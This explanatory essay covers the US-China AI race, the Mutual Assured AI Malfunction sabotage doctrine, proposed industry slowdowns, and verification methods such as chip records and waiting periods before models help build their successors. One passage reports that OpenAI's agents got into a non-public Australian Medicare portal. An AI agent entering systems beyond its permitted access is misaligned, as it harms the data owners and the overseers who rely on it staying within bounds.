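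The lead could be more durable than the gap between models suggests. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling contributes equally, each doubling is worth about three months. American companies could therefore halve the computing power they use for research and lose only about three months of their lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the national advantage lower, at nine to one, but still thinks the US has room to slow down. He also notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose very little time.

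All these estimates depend on keeping the advantage in chips. In testimony to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor governments can control. The estimates also depend on security. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing models and research secrets. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, rejects the idea of slowing down and sides with President Trump.

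A country or company with a lead may not use it to make its systems safer. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined the United States having a two-year lead and using perhaps six months of it to make its systems safe, though he admitted that the plan might be futile. A company that has worked hard to get ahead may keep finding reasons to stay there. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy no longer requires it to pause unless it has a significant lead, and the company itself judges whether its lead is large enough.

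In November 2026 Anthropic gave up some of its lead when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also moved more than 100 employees from developing capabilities to safety and security, and barred each new model from research on its successor's capabilities for 14 days. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is an eighth of a 12-month lead and a quarter of a six-month one, roughly the share he suggested in the interview.

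But Anthropic was giving up its own lead, and America's lead shrinks only if the other American companies slow down too. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also argues, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence to set a good example. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks a leading company has more power to raise its rivals' standards.

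### Deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different strategy. They think a state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin by using spies to corrupt a training run, then launch cyber attacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

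The attack that Katzke and Futerman treat as a danger of racing is, in this scheme, what discourages states from racing. For it to work:

1. Rivals must be able to see when a project is getting close to dominance.
2. Each state must know what would provoke an attack.
3. An attack must delay the project by a useful amount.
4. An attack must be unlikely to start a war.

Rivals can probably see a good deal of each other's AI progress, since large data centres are visible from space and AI companies are not on course to keep out a determined state's spies. But satellite images do not show better algorithms or unreleased models, and better security would hide still more. A government that protects its lead from theft therefore also makes it harder for a rival to confirm that the project is harmless.

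Sabotaging a rival's project can be worthwhile for a state even if the project will probably fail. Suppose the rival's success would do the state 100 units of harm, sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of preventing that success, and there is a 10 per cent chance that sabotage starts a war that does the state another 100 units of harm. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the state thinks the project has more than a 20 per cent chance of success. At that threshold, it would attack four projects that were going to fail for every one that would have succeeded. If the war would do 500 units of harm, sabotage would never be worthwhile, and the threat of it would not deter a rival that knew this.

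Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are especially worried about AI that speeds up its own development by automating AI research. Amodei writes that such recursive self-improvement is already starting across the industry, and Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its systems, although people still direct the research. Because this change is gradual, it isn't obvious how much automation should lead another state to attack.

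In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argued that MAIM does not yet meet the conditions for deterrence. He favours earlier and clearer red lines, because one at self-improving AI is hard to observe and may leave too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that nuclear deterrence has worked without perfectly clear lines.

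The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an AI company might cross a vague line during ordinary commercial work, whereas a government knows whether it has fired a missile. Deterrence also requires a promise not to attack a rival that shows restraint, since a state that expects an attack however it behaves gains nothing by holding back.

Sabotage would work best early on, while a project depended on a few large sites. Destroying one of these would waste months of work and chips that are hard to replace. But developers can keep copies of their models elsewhere, and their researchers would still know how to train them. Sabotage can also be expensive, as Stuxnet probably was for its makers. If each attack gained only three months, a state would have to keep attacking, and its rival would have time to disperse and protect its data centres.

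RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questions the comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and mutual assured destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to strike first to prevent a future danger. That could give both sides a reason to strike early in a crisis. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree in advance on a ladder of responses and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

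Accidents could also look like sabotage. Parrack notes that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese AI laboratory, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the American government, and a real saboteur could blame runaway agents. The threat of sabotage may well discourage a secret crash programme to build superintelligence, but it is much less suited to restraining companies that improve their products month by month.

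### Agreeing to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading American AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. More than 1,300 employees had signed by the time the think tank IFP published its recommendations on the subject. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories want the ability to slow down later and are not asking anyone to slow down now.

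The case for an agreement also has four premises:

1. The competitors would rather all slow down than all race.
2. Each could check that the others had slowed down.
3. A competitor would lose more than it gained by cheating.
4. The rules would reduce the danger and would not simply protect the companies already in front.

The American companies say they want to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's first essay within 48 hours. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is better evidence than these statements, because the company gave something up by delaying.

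The governments are harder to persuade. Trump has rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. The accusation is self-interested but has some basis, because Amodei wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, and an agreement that slowed both countries equally would preserve the American lead. Japan demanded something in return for accepting a smaller fleet in 1922, and China would probably demand something in return for slowing down.

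The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to this problem. The model has four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the article, Amodei's essay assumes the last of these. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. If that is right, sharing information about accidents could do more to support an agreement than export controls.

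That makes Chinese beliefs about the danger important. The November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party journal, suggests that worries about human survival have reached official circles. Chinese academics are also following the American debate, and Fudan University has published an account of Anthropic's earlier proposal for a coordinated slowdown. But the *Qiushi* article is a single piece that stops short of calling for a slowdown, so it is weak evidence of what China's leaders would accept.

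Amodei proposes that each company let outside evaluators check on it with the kind of access an employee has, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators could examine offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to match the commitment.

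Evaluators could check some rules much more easily than others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit to stop AI from building its successors without human involvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model before using it to help develop the next one. An evaluator inside the company could check this by comparing the date training ended with the date the model started this work, which would be far easier than measuring how fast the company's AI was improving.

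Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each new model does most of the work on the next. A 14-day wait before each new model starts that work would lengthen the cycle by up to 12 per cent, to 134 days. A 90-day wait would lengthen it by up to 75 per cent, to 210 days. The delay would be shorter if older models could do much of the work in the meantime.

The most practical proposals for agreements between countries start with chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would check records from a sample of chips against the developer's account of its work. If a secret training run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, checking 300 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used in the run. The method fails if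 those chips are missing from the register that inspectors sample from, so the parties would also have to track chips from the factory onwards.

RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) describes chips that can communicate quickly only within a small, fixed group. Such chips could run models that answer customers' questions, but could not easily be combined for the largest training runs. However, the line between these uses is becoming less clear, because a data centre running thousands of AI agents on AI research may look much like one where the agents are answering customers.

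The New Indian Express compares the problem of verifying an AI agreement with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which prohibited tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. Amodei's plan has four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, with a speed limit in between. The lowest level is the most realistic for now. It would also be hard to verify, but both governments would have little to gain by breaking it. IFP recommends using the talks between the two countries to prepare ways of verifying more ambitious agreements.

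The American agreement signed so far contains no penalties for cheating. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Gan expects it not to slow the race because it doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI.

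*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a stricter scheme in which a developer pauses certain work if its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers pause similar work when they hear of the failure. The scheme has four versions, in which the pause depends on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or the law. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, so Amodei wants an exemption for cooperation on safety.

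The US government has shown that it can delay American AI companies. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reports. A law requiring the government to use this power predictably could make competition between these companies safer.

No one has that kind of power over China and the United States. On 25 September 2026, after a visit by President Xi, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. When Trump and Xi met again around the November summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, press reports mentioned human control over military decisions. The two governments' written statements did not include that or the "joint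 guardrails" Trump spoke of, so any promise on either would be hard to verify and easy to deny.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, a quick explanation might persuade Chinese officials that the break-in was an accident. The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before SALT I.

**Would the rules protect incumbents?** Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public when he asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but does not want the companies to regulate themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, warns that companies with large legal teams would write rules that keep others out. Compliance costs can have this effect. If they came to $50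 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would pay 0.1 per cent of it, while one with revenue of $100 million would pay half.

Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit this explanation well. He opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, and he wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would also not affect most start-ups.

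Who benefits would depend on the kind of limit. If every company had to improve more slowly, the leaders would stay ahead. If no company could go beyond a certain level of capability without proof of safety, the leaders would reach the limit first and have to wait while the others caught up. Amodei has proposed limits of both kinds.
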